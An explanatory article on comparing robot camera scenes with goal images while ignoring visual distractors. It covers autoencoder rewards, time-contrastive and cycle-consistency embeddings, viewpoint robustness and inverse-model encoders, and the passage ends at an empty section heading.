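# Comparing a scene with a goal image: representations that ignore visual distractors

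## Why a goal image says more than the task

A goal image is a picture of a desired end state that a person gives as a task to a robot, or to any agent that acts on camera images. For example, someone who wants a mug on a tray can give the robot a photograph of the mug on the tray. The photograph specifies details that a sentence leaves out, such as the mug's distance from the tray's edge, and taking it requires no programming.

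But the camera captures everything in view, including things that don't matter to the task. The photograph of the mug also shows the morning light, a television on the far wall and a second mug near the edge of the table. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024), a study of robots that follow hand-drawn goals, calls goal images "over-specified" for this reason. Visible details that are irrelevant to the task are distractors, and some of them will have changed by the time the robot starts work. Methods for comparing a scene with a goal image differ in whether they ignore only distractors the robot cannot affect, such as the television, or also those it could move but has no reason to, such as the second mug.

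### Two uses of one picture

An agent that takes goal images needs a goal-conditioned policy, a rule π(a | s, g) that chooses an action a from the current observation s and a goal g, so that one trained network serves many goals. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal for such an agent as a pair made up of an embedding, which is a vector of numbers that represents the goal, and a function that measures progress towards it. A goal image can supply either part.

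When the goal image is used as an input, the policy receives it alongside the live camera view. Training then requires recorded behaviour labelled with goals, which can be obtained easily by treating the last frame of a demonstration as the goal image for all the earlier frames. Sundaresan and colleagues relabelled a dataset of 80,000 robot demonstrations this way before converting the last frames into sketches. But the last frame of a demonstration shares its lighting, its background and most of the objects that don't matter to the task with every earlier frame, so a policy trained this way rarely sees a goal image that differs from the scene in anything except the task.

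General-purpose models now accept goal images without any robot training. In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a robot arm through motion tools and gave it a picture of the arrangement they wanted. The arm succeeded in all three trials of arranging a T shape and all three of arranging fruit, taking about 16 and 12 minutes on average, respectively. They did not run either task without the picture for comparison, and three trials cannot show how the model treats irrelevant content.

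The second use of a goal image is as a source of reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error using a numerical reward, which someone has to provide. The reward can be the negative of a goal distance, which measures how far the current scene is from the goal image. Irrelevant differences between the two may confuse the policy when they reach it as input, but they do more harm in the reward because the agent learns to reduce them along with the relevant ones.

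### Why pixel distance fails

The simplest goal distance is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the two images. For example, in a 64 by 64 greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, a cube might cover 6 by 6 pixels and differ from the table by 0.5. If the cube is in the wrong place and doesn't overlap its target, the images differ at 72 pixels, 36 where the cube is and 36 where it should be, so the distance is 72 × 0.25 = 18. If the cube is exactly on its target but brighter lighting raises all 4,096 pixels by 0.1, the distance is 4,096 × 0.01 ≈ 41. By this measure, the finished task in brighter light is more than twice as far from the goal as the unfinished task in the original light.

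The sum is also a poor guide when the lighting doesn't change. As the cube slides towards its target, the sum stays at 18 until the outlines begin to overlap, then falls by 3 per pixel over the last six pixels. For most of the way, the agent gets no signal that a push has helped.

A steady change in lighting adds the same 41 to the distance for every position of the cube, so it leaves their ranking intact. It matters if the light changes partway through, or if a fixed threshold decides when the task is done. Irrelevant pixels that the agent controls are a worse problem. Suppose the robot's arm covers 200 pixels, also at a contrast of 0.5, and the goal image shows no arm. Keeping the arm in view then adds 200 × 0.25 = 50 to the distance, while moving the cube all the way to its target reduces it by only 18. An agent that considers only the immediate reward does best to withdraw its arm and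 leave the cube alone.

### Imagined goals and the autoencoder

An early approach was to compress the images of the scene and the goal and measure the distance between the compressed versions. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called RIG, which does this with a variational autoencoder. An encoder network turns an image into a short vector z, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from z. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt image plus a penalty that keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution.

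A random policy moves the arm and collects images, 10,000 of them for most of the simulated tasks, and the autoencoder trains on these. The policy then learns entirely in the space of the autoencoder's vectors, with reward r = −‖z − z_g‖, where z_g is the vector of the goal. During training, the agent draws z_g at random from the normal distribution, so no person has to supply pictures. These random draws are the "imagined goals". At test time, the encoder turns the user's photograph into z_g.

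In a simulated pushing task, Nair and colleagues changed only the reward, and the agent learned faster with latent distance than with pixel error. In 15 test pushes with a real arm, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its goal, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline that used raw images and pixel error. Because the baseline also lacked the compressed input, this second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. For the simulated tests, they made each goal image by setting the environment to the goal position and capturing an image of it, so the goal image and the scene had the same lighting and background. They also scored the final positions of both the arm and the object, which treats the arm as part of the goal.

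### What a reconstruction objective stores

An autoencoder is trained without reference to a task. Its training error adds up over pixels, so the vector z fills with whatever varies across the training images and covers a large area. In the cube example, suppose the training images contain two light levels, 0.1 apart, and two cube positions, all equally common. An autoencoder that leaves out the light and always paints the average brightness is wrong by 0.05 at every pixel, a squared error of about 10 per image. If it instead leaves out the cube's position and paints a half-strength cube in both places, the squared error is 72 × 0.0625 = 4.5. With room for only one number in z, storing the light gives the lower error. A background that never changes takes up no room in z, because the decoder can memorise it. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025)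 states that autoencoders ignore features with little effect on reconstruction, and a small cube is such a feature.

The weakness soon appeared in follow-up work. In *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) gave the puck a random colour in each episode, and plain RIG never improved on its initial random policy. This was partly because of its practice goals, since it would imagine a red puck when only a blue one was on the table. When they gave the autoencoder the first image of the episode as context, z had to hold only what changed afterwards, and performance approached that of an agent with access to the true positions. But z would still include any distractor that changes during the episode, such as a television or a second mug that the arm has knocked.

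Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) found in *ROLL* that the robot arm was itself a distractor. The autoencoder encoded the arm along with the rest of the image, so the reward depended on the arm's position even though the user cared only about the object. They worked from the idea that goals in manipulation usually concern the movable objects in a scene. This excludes the arm and the wall, but not movable distractors such as a second mug.

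Contrastive learning trains an encoder without a decoder, using pairs of views. Two views of the same thing should get similar embeddings, and views of different things should get dissimilar ones. The second requirement prevents collapse, in which the network satisfies the first trivially by giving all inputs nearly the same embedding. Whoever chooses the pairs decides what counts as irrelevant. For example, if two views of the same thing show one table under two lamps, brightness doesn't help match them, so the embedding can discard it.

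*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives exact solutions for training by comparing embeddings and training by reconstruction, using linear models and data made of useful features plus irrelevant noise. When the irrelevant features are large, methods that compare embeddings can work with a looser match between the training variations and the noise than reconstruction needs. When the irrelevant features are small, reconstruction has the advantage. With either method, more data doesn't make up for a poor match, though it can in supervised learning. The proofs cover only linear models. The image experiments point the same way for severe corruption, but they test photo classification and involve no robots.

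### How the scene and the picture can disagree

Four kinds of mismatch can arise between a goal image and the scene in which the robot has to act.

| Mismatch | On the kitchen table | What an exact match would require |
|---|---|---|
| A distractor only in the scene | Someone has put down a bowl since the photograph | Clearing the bowl away |
| A distractor only in the goal image | The photograph shows a bowl that is now in the dishwasher | Fetching the bowl back |
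| A distractor in both, in different places | The second mug has moved from the left edge to the right | Moving the second mug |
| A different background, light or viewpoint | Morning photograph, evening task, camera nudged sideways | Nothing the robot can do with its arm |

A goal image can also show too little. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes a standard test for household robots, points out that an object outside the frame has many acceptable positions, and that an image may not show that one object belongs inside another.

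The likely mismatches between a goal image and the scene depend on where the image comes from. *SAGE* (2025) uses an image-editing program to produce intermediate goals for unfamiliar tasks and retrieves a stored real photograph for familiar ones. An edited copy of the current view keeps its lighting and clutter, so mismatches in these are more likely with a stored photograph.

Most published tests cover only some of the four. *GR-VIP* (2026), a method for driving a robot to a docking station shown in a goal image, docked in all ten low-light trials. In those trials the robot started facing the station straight on, which is easier than the 16 starting poses of the main test, and only the light and the distance varied. *GIFT* (2026) presents frame sequences of a robot picking up a bottle and placing it in a basket under unfamiliar lighting. Neither test shows how the method handles a second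 bottle in the wrong place.

Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*. They trained one policy to push blocks towards a goal image, and another that receives two clicked points and a task label. An operator made each goal image by first doing the task. In clutter, this could easily jostle the neighbouring blocks, so the image would show them in unintended places. The table gives success rates on the two tasks where the number of objects varied, over 20 trials in the setting without bystanders and 10 in each other setting.

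| Task and scene | Goal image | Clicked points |
|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a spot, no other blocks | 60% | 85% |
| The same, 3 objects | 40% | 70% |
| The same, 5 objects | 30% | 50% |
| Push two blocks together, no other blocks | 60% | 70% |
| The same, 3 objects | 40% | 70% |
| The same, 5 objects | 40% | 70% |

Bui and colleagues suspect that accidental shifts of neighbouring objects in the goal image draw the policy away from its task. The results of the second task are consistent with this, since clutter hurt only the goal-image policy. In the first task, both policies lost similar amounts between the emptiest and the fullest table, 35 percentage points with clicked points and 30 with a goal image. The study did not compare goal images with and without shifted neighbours. Each cell has ten trials, so a gap of 20 points is a difference of two trials.

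### Two kinds of distractor

In the kitchen example, the television is an exogenous distractor because the robot cannot affect it and it does not affect the task. The second mug is a controllable distractor because the robot could move it but has no reason to. An embedding is invariant if it stays the same when only irrelevant content changes, such as the programme on the television. It is sufficient if it keeps everything needed to act optimally, here the positions of the right mug and the tray. It is over-invariant if it also stays the same when something the task depends on changes. For example, if the embedding is the same whether the mug is on the tray or beside it, the goal distance is zero before the robot has done anything. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, set sufficiency and invariance to noise as the two requirements for a good description of a goal.

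Researchers have a precise definition for the television. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), a large comparison of methods on distracting environments, splits the hidden state of the world into a task-relevant part s and a noise part ξ, and assumes that they evolve separately:

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ)

The action a appears only in the first factor, and the reward depends only on s and a. The television fits ξ because the arm does not affect it and it does not affect the reward. The second mug's position does not affect the reward either, but the arm can move it, so a method built on this split must include it in s, along with the mug that matters for the reward.

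The same thing happens in *CF-JEPA* (2026), a world model (a network that predicts what the agent will observe after given actions). It divides its internal state into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, chooses actions using only the controllable part, and assumes that distractors fall in the uncontrollable part. The paper reports that this works well for background pixels and noise, but says the method is limited when something directly interferes with the task, such as an object blocking the view of it. A second mug would fall in the controllable part by construction.

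*AD3* (2024) describes earlier world models that also separate the parts of a scene by whether they are relevant to the reward, which would let them ignore a second mug. But the reward must come from something other than the goal distance. If the goal distance is the reward, every object that affects the distance counts as relevant, so the models cannot use the reward to learn to ignore the second mug.

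*AD3* adds that a distractor can become relevant partway through a task. If the second mug is on the tray, the robot has to move it to make room. So the second mug's position in the current scene might matter even though its position in the goal image should not. ROLL already allowed for this, since its policy received the whole scene and only the goal and the reward used images showing just the objects.

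The two photographs don't show whether the second mug is a distractor. *Rearrangement* includes tasks that require restoring a room to an earlier state, and for a robot doing one of these, a displaced second mug is an error to correct. The person has to supply that information in some other form. *Attacca* (2026), which trains agents to find and interact with objects, pairs each goal image with a mask that marks which pixels belong to the target.

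## Time-Contrastive Networks: recognising the same moment from different cameras

Contrastive learning can make an embedding ignore the camera's position if it is trained on pairs of images that show the same situation from different viewpoints. Two cameras filming the same event provide such pairs at every instant, without any labelling. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) used these pairs to train an embedding, known as TCN, so that a robot could learn a task by watching a person do it.

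### Training on triplets

Two people with smartphones collect the video. One performs the task while filming it from their own viewpoint, and the other moves around with a second phone. An ordinary app keeps the two recordings synchronised. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take a frame from one of the videos. This is the anchor.
2. Take the frame that the other camera recorded at the same instant. This is the positive.
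3. Take a frame from a nearby moment in the anchor's own video. This is the negative, and it often looks more like the anchor than the positive does.
4. Compute the embeddings of all three and adjust the network so that the anchor lies closer to the positive than to the negative.

If f(a), f(p) and f(n) are the three embeddings, the condition in step 4 is

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + m < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where m is a margin, which Sermanet and colleagues set to 0.2. The triplet loss is the amount by which a triplet misses this condition:

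L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m)

For example, suppose the embedding has only two numbers (TCN's has 32). Early in training, the anchor might be at (0.5, 0.2), the positive at (0.1, 0.5) and the negative at (0.4, 0.5). The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 to the positive and 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 to the negative, so the loss is 0.25 − 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.35. Later, the anchor might be in the same place, with the positive at (0.3, 0.3) and the negative at (0.5, 0.8). The squared distances are then 0.05 and 0.36. Since 0.05 + 0.2 is less than 0.36, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the network.

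The margin also rules out collapse, which would leave every triplet with a loss of 0.2.

### What the triplets remove

Suppose one number in the embedding encodes which camera took the image, and differs by 0.5 between the two cameras. This adds 0.25 to the squared distance between the anchor and the positive, but nothing to the distance between the anchor and the negative, because they come from the same camera. Encoding the viewpoint therefore only raises the loss, and training removes it. Encoding the tilt of a bottle lowers the loss, because the tilt is the same in the anchor and the positive but different in the negative.

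Sermanet and colleagues always took the negative from the same recording as the anchor, so a background that stays constant through the video cannot help the network tell the two frames apart. If the negatives had come from recordings made in other rooms, the network could easily have distinguished them from the anchor by the wallpaper.

However, the embedding can still contain content that doesn't help to separate the frames. For example, a second mug might stand still in view of both cameras. If the embedding records the mug's position on the table, that value is the same for all three frames and cancels out of both distances, so the loss is the same as if the mug weren't recorded. Training therefore doesn't ensure that the goal distance will be unaffected when the second mug is in a different place on the robot's table than in the goal image.

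A distractor that changes during the video is worse, because it helps to identify the moment. Examples are the second mug, if the person knocks it, and a television in view of both cameras. TCN's training therefore favours representing whatever changes during a video, whether or not the agent can affect it or has any reason to.

### The single-camera variant

Video from two synchronised cameras is much rarer than ordinary video, so Sermanet and colleagues also tried a version that needs only one camera. Its positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and its negative is a frame more than 0.4 seconds away.

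The single-camera version loses the pairs that train the embedding to ignore viewpoint. The anchor and the positive come from the same camera at almost the same position, so a number in the embedding that records viewpoint adds almost nothing to the distance between them. If the person filming walks around, recording viewpoint can even lower the loss, because the camera barely moves in 0.2 seconds but may be somewhere quite different a few seconds later, which helps to separate the anchor from the negative.

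### What the embedding captures about pouring

Sermanet and colleagues trained TCN on 133 short recordings of people pouring liquids, about 11 minutes in total, and tested it on 30 others. They matched each frame of one test video to the frame with the closest embedding in another, and scored the match in two ways. The alignment error measures how far the matched frame is from the correct point in the action, using key events that a person had marked, such as the first frame with flowing liquid. The classification error measures how often the matched frame differs in attributes such as the tilt of the container.

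The paper compares TCN with a network trained only to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and with *shuffle and learn*, which trains a network to judge whether video frames are in the right order. The last three columns of the table give the errors for individual attributes.

| Embedding | Alignment error | Classification error | Hand touches container | Liquid is flowing | Receiving cup has liquid |
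|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random frame | 28.1% | 54.2% | 49.9% | 49.2% | 48.4% |
| ImageNet features | 29.8% | 51.9% | 47.4% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Shuffle and learn | 22.8% | 27.0% | 17.2% | 25.7% | 28.0% |
| TCN, one camera | 25.8% | 24.3% | 12.6% | 21.6% | 31.9% |
| TCN, two cameras | 18.8% | 21.4% | 7.8% | 22.7% | 31.5% |

The second camera helped most with alignment and hand position. It made almost no difference to the two liquid attributes, and shuffle and learn did better at telling whether the receiving cup had anything in it. Sermanet and colleagues argue that the network can only tell neighbouring frames apart by modelling the liquid or the pose of hands and objects. Either would be enough, and a hand is probably easier to see than the level of liquid in a cup. Two other contrastive losses gave similar overall results, and one lowered the error for the receiving cup to 27.7%.

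The paper also reports that two-camera training was 15 times faster than single-camera training when a small labelled set was used to choose which version of each network to keep. When the versions were chosen without labels, the two-camera network with the triplet loss took longer than the single-camera one, at 397,000 training steps against 266,000.

### Following a demonstration

To turn the embedding into a reward, Sermanet and colleagues compared the robot's camera image at each time step with the frame at the same time step of a demonstration video. In effect, every frame of the demonstration serves as a goal image for its own moment. If v is the embedding of the demonstration frame and w that of the robot's image, the reward is

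R = −α‖w − v‖² − β√(γ + ‖w − v‖²)

where α and β are weights and γ is a small constant. With both weights at 1 and γ negligible, a distance of 2 gives a squared term of 4 and a root term of 2, so the squared term dominates and gives the robot a strong signal when it is far off. At a distance of 0.1, the terms are 0.01 and 0.1, and the root term keeps the reward sensitive to small errors.

Time-Contrastive Networks tests its embedding on a real robot arm that had to pour beads into a cup. The embedding was trained on about an hour of video, divided equally between people pouring, people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and robot arms handling cups. The arm then learned from a single video of a person pouring liquid. It made ten attempts per round of learning, each scored by the weight of beads in the receiving cup, up to 189 grams. The arm poured reliably with the two-camera embedding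 after 10 rounds, or 20 with a different demonstration, but failed with each of the other embeddings.

The single-camera embedding failed despite training on the same footage as the two-camera version. Its classification error was only three points higher, which alone would not have predicted the failure. Its alignment error was seven points higher, which may matter more here because the reward depends on matching the robot's progress to the right part of the demonstration.

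The demonstration and the robot's scene differed in viewpoint, what was poured and whether a hand or a gripper poured it. But the embedding had already trained on video from robot cameras, so this tested whether it could match two kinds of view, not whether it could handle a new camera position. The paper reports no test that adds, removes or moves an irrelevant object. A simulated arm also learned to move plates between two dish racks after 10 rounds, but the paper gives no scores for other embeddings on this task.

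### Copying poses from new angles

In a second set of experiments, a robot copied a person's pose without trial and error. Three phones on tripods filmed people and robots from 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and TCN trained on these recordings. A small network then learned to predict the robot's eight joint positions from the embedding. It could learn this from images of the robot, whose joint positions are known, or from images of people trying to imitate a robot's pose.

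Random joint positions gave an average error of 42.4% of each joint's range. The error was 38.8% with only the robot's images of itself and 33.4% with only the human examples. Adding TCN to the robot's images of itself reduced it to 32.1%, slightly better than the human examples alone, and combining all three gave 29.5%. No method could reach zero error because people and robots have different bodies. Without human examples, the prediction for the joint that swings the arm sideways was worse than random.

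The paper's clearest test of unfamiliar viewpoints is in its pose experiments. Sermanet and colleagues tested the network trained on all three sources with the camera at 30, 90 and 150 degrees, angles absent from training. The error rose but stayed below that of the network trained only on human examples. Halving the camera's distance gave a similar result. Two of the new angles lie between training cameras and the third is 30 degrees beyond them, so the test shows robustness to moderate changes in viewpoint.

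### From the same instant to the same stage

TCN's two-camera training needs synchronised recordings of a single event. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) introduced temporal cycle-consistency, or TCC, which instead uses separate videos of the same kind of action. TCC takes a frame from one video, finds its closest match in another, and then searches the first video for the frame closest to that match. If the embedding captures the stage of the action, the second search returns the original frame.

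Each match is a weighted average over frames, with closer frames weighted more heavily, so that the network can learn from small changes. For a trip that starts at frame i, the loss is

L = (i − μ)² / σ² + λ log σ

where μ is the average position of the frames it returns to, σ is their spread and λ is a weight. For example, a trip that starts at frame 10 and returns to frame 13 on average, with a spread of 2, has a first term of 9/4 = 2.25. A wall that looks the same throughout a video is no help in finding the way back to frame 10.

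Dwibedi and colleagues compared TCC with a TCN that learned from one video at a time. When both networks were trained from scratch on the pouring videos, a classifier using TCC's embedding identified the phase of the action in 90.2% of frames, compared with 84.6% for TCN. When both started from ImageNet weights, the scores were closer, at 91.8% and 90.4%. Later, *Learning by Aligning Videos in Time* (2021) compared the two on 11 sports and exercise actions. TCC identified phases slightly better, but TCN did better at keeping matched frames in the right order. TCC's main advantage is therefore that it can use videos that weren't recorded together.

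Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, turned TCC into a reward for agents whose bodies differ from the demonstrator's. TCN's reward is a poor fit for this because it compares frames at the same time step. In their simulated sweeping task, an agent shaped like a long stick needed 48 steps on average while a small gripper needed 111, so at step 40 the two would be at different stages. XIRL instead uses a single goal, which is the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations:

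r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

Here φ(s) is the embedding of the current image, g is the average goal and κ is a scaling constant. Averaging doesn't remove a distractor that the embedding records. If the second mug ends up in a different place in each demonstration, g will correspond roughly to the mug's average position, and the robot can earn reward by moving the mug there.

In the sweeping task, an agent pushes three blocks into a marked zone. For each of four bodies, Zakka and colleagues trained the embedding on videos of the other three, then used the resulting reward to train the remaining agent. It needed fewer attempts to learn than with the alternatives, including a single-camera TCN. It also did at least as well as with the environment's own reward, which only counts the blocks in the zone. They did not test a two-camera TCN and had not yet trained a policy on a real robot.

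The sweeping task shows little about distractors. A fixed overhead camera viewed the whole scene. All three blocks belonged in the zone, so there was no movable object that the agent should leave alone.

A year later, Kumar, Zamora and colleagues found in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) that XIRL learned task progress much less well when the demonstrations looked different from the robot's scene. They replaced the images with boxes around the detected objects and the distances between them, then trained on these with TCC. Their robot learned a real pushing task better this way than with a hand-designed reward. The boxes leave out texture, lighting and wallpaper, but the embedding averages over every detected object, so a second mug still affects it.

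TCC is still in use. *BATCH* (2026) uses an extended version to align videos of people with videos of robots that work at different speeds. Other researchers compute the reward without comparing images. In *X-Sim*, Dan, Kedia and Chao (2025) reconstruct the scene of a human video in simulation, track how the objects move and reward a simulated robot for moving them in the same way. The reward therefore does not depend on how an object looks from a particular camera. They report 30% better task progress on average than baselines based on hand tracking or on transfer from simulation, and say that the resulting policies also work from new camera viewpoints.

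### Viewpoint in 2025 and 2026

Changes in viewpoint are still a problem for much larger models. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) tested π0.5, a general-purpose policy that takes images and a verbal instruction, on simulated tasks with the cameras moved sideways around the scene. The policy's success rate fell from 48.9% to 30.1% when the cameras were 60 to 90 degrees from their usual position.

One remedy is to train on more views. *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026) compared a policy trained from one camera angle with another trained on angles up to 20 degrees either side. When the test camera moved by 10 or 20 degrees, the policy trained on one angle got sharply worse. The performance of the policy trained on more angles fell much less, although it was not fully invariant to the camera's position.

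Like TCN, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) pairs simultaneous frames from different cameras. It records each demonstration with three synchronised cameras and trains the policy to choose consistent actions from all three, but it doesn't require the embeddings to match.

Matching the embeddings themselves risks over-invariance. *PAIR* (2026) points out that two images can look alike even when the robot is in quite different positions, because the camera has also moved. Aligning views without information about the camera can therefore produce false matches. *PAIR* gives the network the direction of the camera's rays and pulls together the embeddings of images in which the robot's own state is similar, whichever camera they came from.

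The largest gains come from adding information about the objects during training. *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to choose actions and to estimate where the gripper and the task-relevant objects are relative to the camera. Once trained, the policy needs only images. In simulation, this training raised average success at unfamiliar viewpoints from 37.4% to 78.4%. On four real tasks, the policy reached 68.1%, compared with 3.1% for ordinary imitation from a fixed camera and 30.6% for the best alternative tested.

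The training labels in *ViewPACT* specify in advance which objects matter, unlike anything in TCN or TCC. Tu and colleagues also tested changes to the objects and the scene, where the gains were smaller. But these tests, like the others from 2026, measure how well a policy copes with changes in its live camera view. They don't involve a goal image, so they don't show what happens when the second mug's position in that image differs from its position on the table.

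## When contrast over time learns the distractor

Time-Contrastive Networks tends to encode whatever changes during a video, including the picture on a background television. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran et al., 2024) gives an example small enough to calculate how this fails.

### Two bits that flip

The example has two hidden bits, a task state s and an exogenous noise ξ, and each starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees a frame of m + 2 bits: ξ itself, l noisy copies of ξ, m − l noisy copies of s, and s itself. Each noisy copy matches its original with probability 0.8. Raising l fills more of the frame with ξ, like a larger television on the wall.

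The agent acts once. Action 0 sets the task bit to 1 and action 1 sets it to 0, while the noise bit flips regardless of the action. The reward is 1 if the task bit keeps its initial value, so the agent has to know s to choose correctly. If it knows only ξ, it can only guess, and it earns the reward half the time.

The training videos don't record the agent's actions. The agent always picks the action that flips the task bit, so both bits flip in every video.

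Contrastive learning over time trains a classifier on pairs of frames. Half of the pairs are real, meaning that one frame followed the other in a video, and half combine frames from different videos. The classifier sees only the embeddings and has to estimate the probability that a pair is real. Suppose the embedding has room for one bit and the encoder picks s. Out of eight typical pairs, the four real ones all show a flip, and so do two of the four mismatched ones by chance. If there is no flip, the pair must be mismatched. If there is a flip, the best estimate is 4/6, or 2/3. The average squared error is

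(4 × (1/3)² + 2 × (2/3)²) / 8 = 1/6

compared with 1/4 for an embedding that records nothing.

If the representation encodes ξ instead, the loss is again 1/6, because ξ also flips in all the real pairs and half of the mismatched ones. This is true for every value of l, so contrastive learning cannot distinguish the two encoders even when the noise takes up very little of the frame.

The tie depends on the agent in the video always flipping the task bit. If it had acted at random, a flip of s would be no more common in real pairs than in mismatched ones. The encoder that reads s would then have a loss of 1/4, and training would favour the one that reads the noise. An embedding with room for both bits doesn't help either, because reaching the lowest loss, 0.1, requires recording the noise along with the task.

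### Why predicting the next frame holds up better

Forward modelling trains an encoder together with a network that predicts the next frame from the embedding. An encoder that reads s can predict the next s and the likely values of its copies, but it has to guess ξ and its l copies. Misra and colleagues calculated how much worse each encoder's predictions are than those of a predictor that knows both bits:

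- reading the task bit: ln 2 + 0.193 × l
- reading the noise bit: ln 2 + 0.193 × (m − l)

With m = 10 and l = 2, the losses are 1.08 for the task bit and 2.24 for the noise bit, so training selects the right encoder. With l = 8, the losses swap and training selects the wrong one. Forward modelling therefore works in this example as long as noise accounts for less than half of the copies. As with an autoencoder, training could still favour encoding a big television over a small mug.

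The calculation also assumes that the network predicts each bit separately. A network that modelled the bits jointly could learn that the copies of ξ tend to agree with ξ, whatever its value. Its extra loss would then be ln 2 with either encoder, so the two encoders would tie under forward modelling as well. In their experiments, Misra and colleagues used squared error, which treats pixels separately.

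### Diamonds over the game

Misra and colleagues tested both objectives in a 12 by 12 grid, where the agent has to reach a key, and in two tasks from the first-person shooter ViZDoom. To add exogenous noise, they drew ten coloured diamonds over the image. The diamonds started each episode in random positions and then followed a fixed path. The researchers trained each encoder on video, froze it and trained a policy on its output. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

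Policies learned successfully with both objectives when there were no diamonds. Adding diamonds made the contrastive embedding fail completely in both the grid and ViZDoom. Forward modelling still worked, although much less well in the grid, where it got significantly worse as the diamonds grew larger or more numerous. Images reconstructed from the contrastive embedding showed the diamonds but missed information about the agent's situation.

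Misra and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise real pairs from the diamonds' predictable motion alone. The diamonds' colours may also have helped, since frames from different episodes would usually show different colours. When they redrew the diamonds at random at every step of the grid task, so that a network could not predict them from the previous frame, adding more diamonds only slightly reduced the performance of forward modelling.

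### The limit on learning from video alone

Misra and colleagues prove that both objectives can recover the task state from a manageable amount of video when there is no exogenous noise. They also prove that exogenous noise imposes a worst-case limit on every method that learns a compact encoder from video alone.

The theorem assumes that the video shows every reachable state reasonably often, and that whoever acted in the video did not react to the noise. The method turns the video into an encoder that sorts frames into at most L categories. The encoder then stays fixed while an agent practises the task, seeing only the category of each frame. For any ε between 0 and 1, if

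L ≤ 2^(1/(4ε) − 1)

then there is a task on which the agent's return is more than ε below the best possible, however much video and practice it has. For example, with ε = 0.01 the limit is 2²⁴, so even an encoder with 16.8 million categories is not enough. The task state in the proof is a single bit.

The proof uses frames made of many bits, 25 in this example, and the agent controls one of them. The other bits each flip with probability 1/3. The agent in the video acts so that its own bit flips equally often, so the video looks the same whichever bit it controls. To be sure of keeping the controlled bit, the encoder must keep all 25. But an agent that can try actions and see the whole frame can learn the tasks easily.

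The theorem doesn't apply to an encoder that continues to train during practice, and it describes the worst case. Misra and colleagues expect video to be enough in some easier cases. For example, the background may contain so many people that the encoder can't memorise them all and does better by representing the agent.

### Predicting the action instead

If the actions are recorded, the encoder can instead be trained with an inverse model, which predicts the agent's action from the embeddings of two frames. In the two-bit example, the recorded action always equals s, so the model predicts it perfectly if the encoder reads s but can only guess if the encoder reads ξ, with a log loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This breaks the tie between the two encoders, however much of the frame the noise covers.

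Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, introduced a method called AC-State that predicts the first action on the way from one observation to another k steps later. Here f is the encoder, and k varies at random during training:

L = −log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k)

Looking several steps ahead matters because a one-step inverse model can merge situations that the agent needs to tell apart.

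To see why exogenous noise drops out, write s and e for the controllable and exogenous parts of the first observation x, and s′ and e′ for those of the later observation x′. The probability of reaching x′ after action a is

P(x′ | x, a, k) = q(x′ | s′, e′) · P(s′ | s, a, k) · P(e′ | e, k)

where q is the probability of that particular image given the two parts. Only the middle factor depends on the action. Using Bayes' rule to find the probability of each action means dividing by the sum over all the actions, and the other two factors cancel:

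P(a | x, x′, k) = π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, k) / Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, b, k)

where π is the policy that collected the data. If a television shows a certain scene, it is equally likely to do so whether the arm moved left or right, so it says nothing about the action.

This shows that the best predictor doesn't need the noise, but the encoder could still store it. AC-State therefore also limits how much information the encoder can pass on and forces its output into a finite set of codes. Lamb and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the smallest encoder that predicts actions as well as possible recovers exactly the control-endogenous state, which is everything the agent can control plus anything that affects its control.

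The proof assumes that there are finitely many controllable states, that they respond predictably to actions, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. It also assumes that the data covers these states well and that the policy used to collect it does not depend on the noise. The last condition could fail in ordinary demonstrations. If an operator tends to reach left when the adverts start, the television helps to predict the action. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) identifies settings in which AC-State fails even when these assumptions hold. It corrects the number of steps the method needs and adds a loss for predicting the next embedding from the current embedding and action.

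Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions in front of a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys. The learned codes matched the nine positions perfectly, while an autoencoder merged positions that looked similar. In a simulation of nine mazes, each with its own agent, video alone couldn't reveal which agent mattered. AC-State received one agent's actions, kept that agent's position and discarded the other eight mazes.

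Misra and colleagues also tested ACRO, an encoder trained to predict actions, in their games. It performed best across all the tasks and held up much better than forward modelling as they added diamonds or made them larger.

### Goals made of discrete codes

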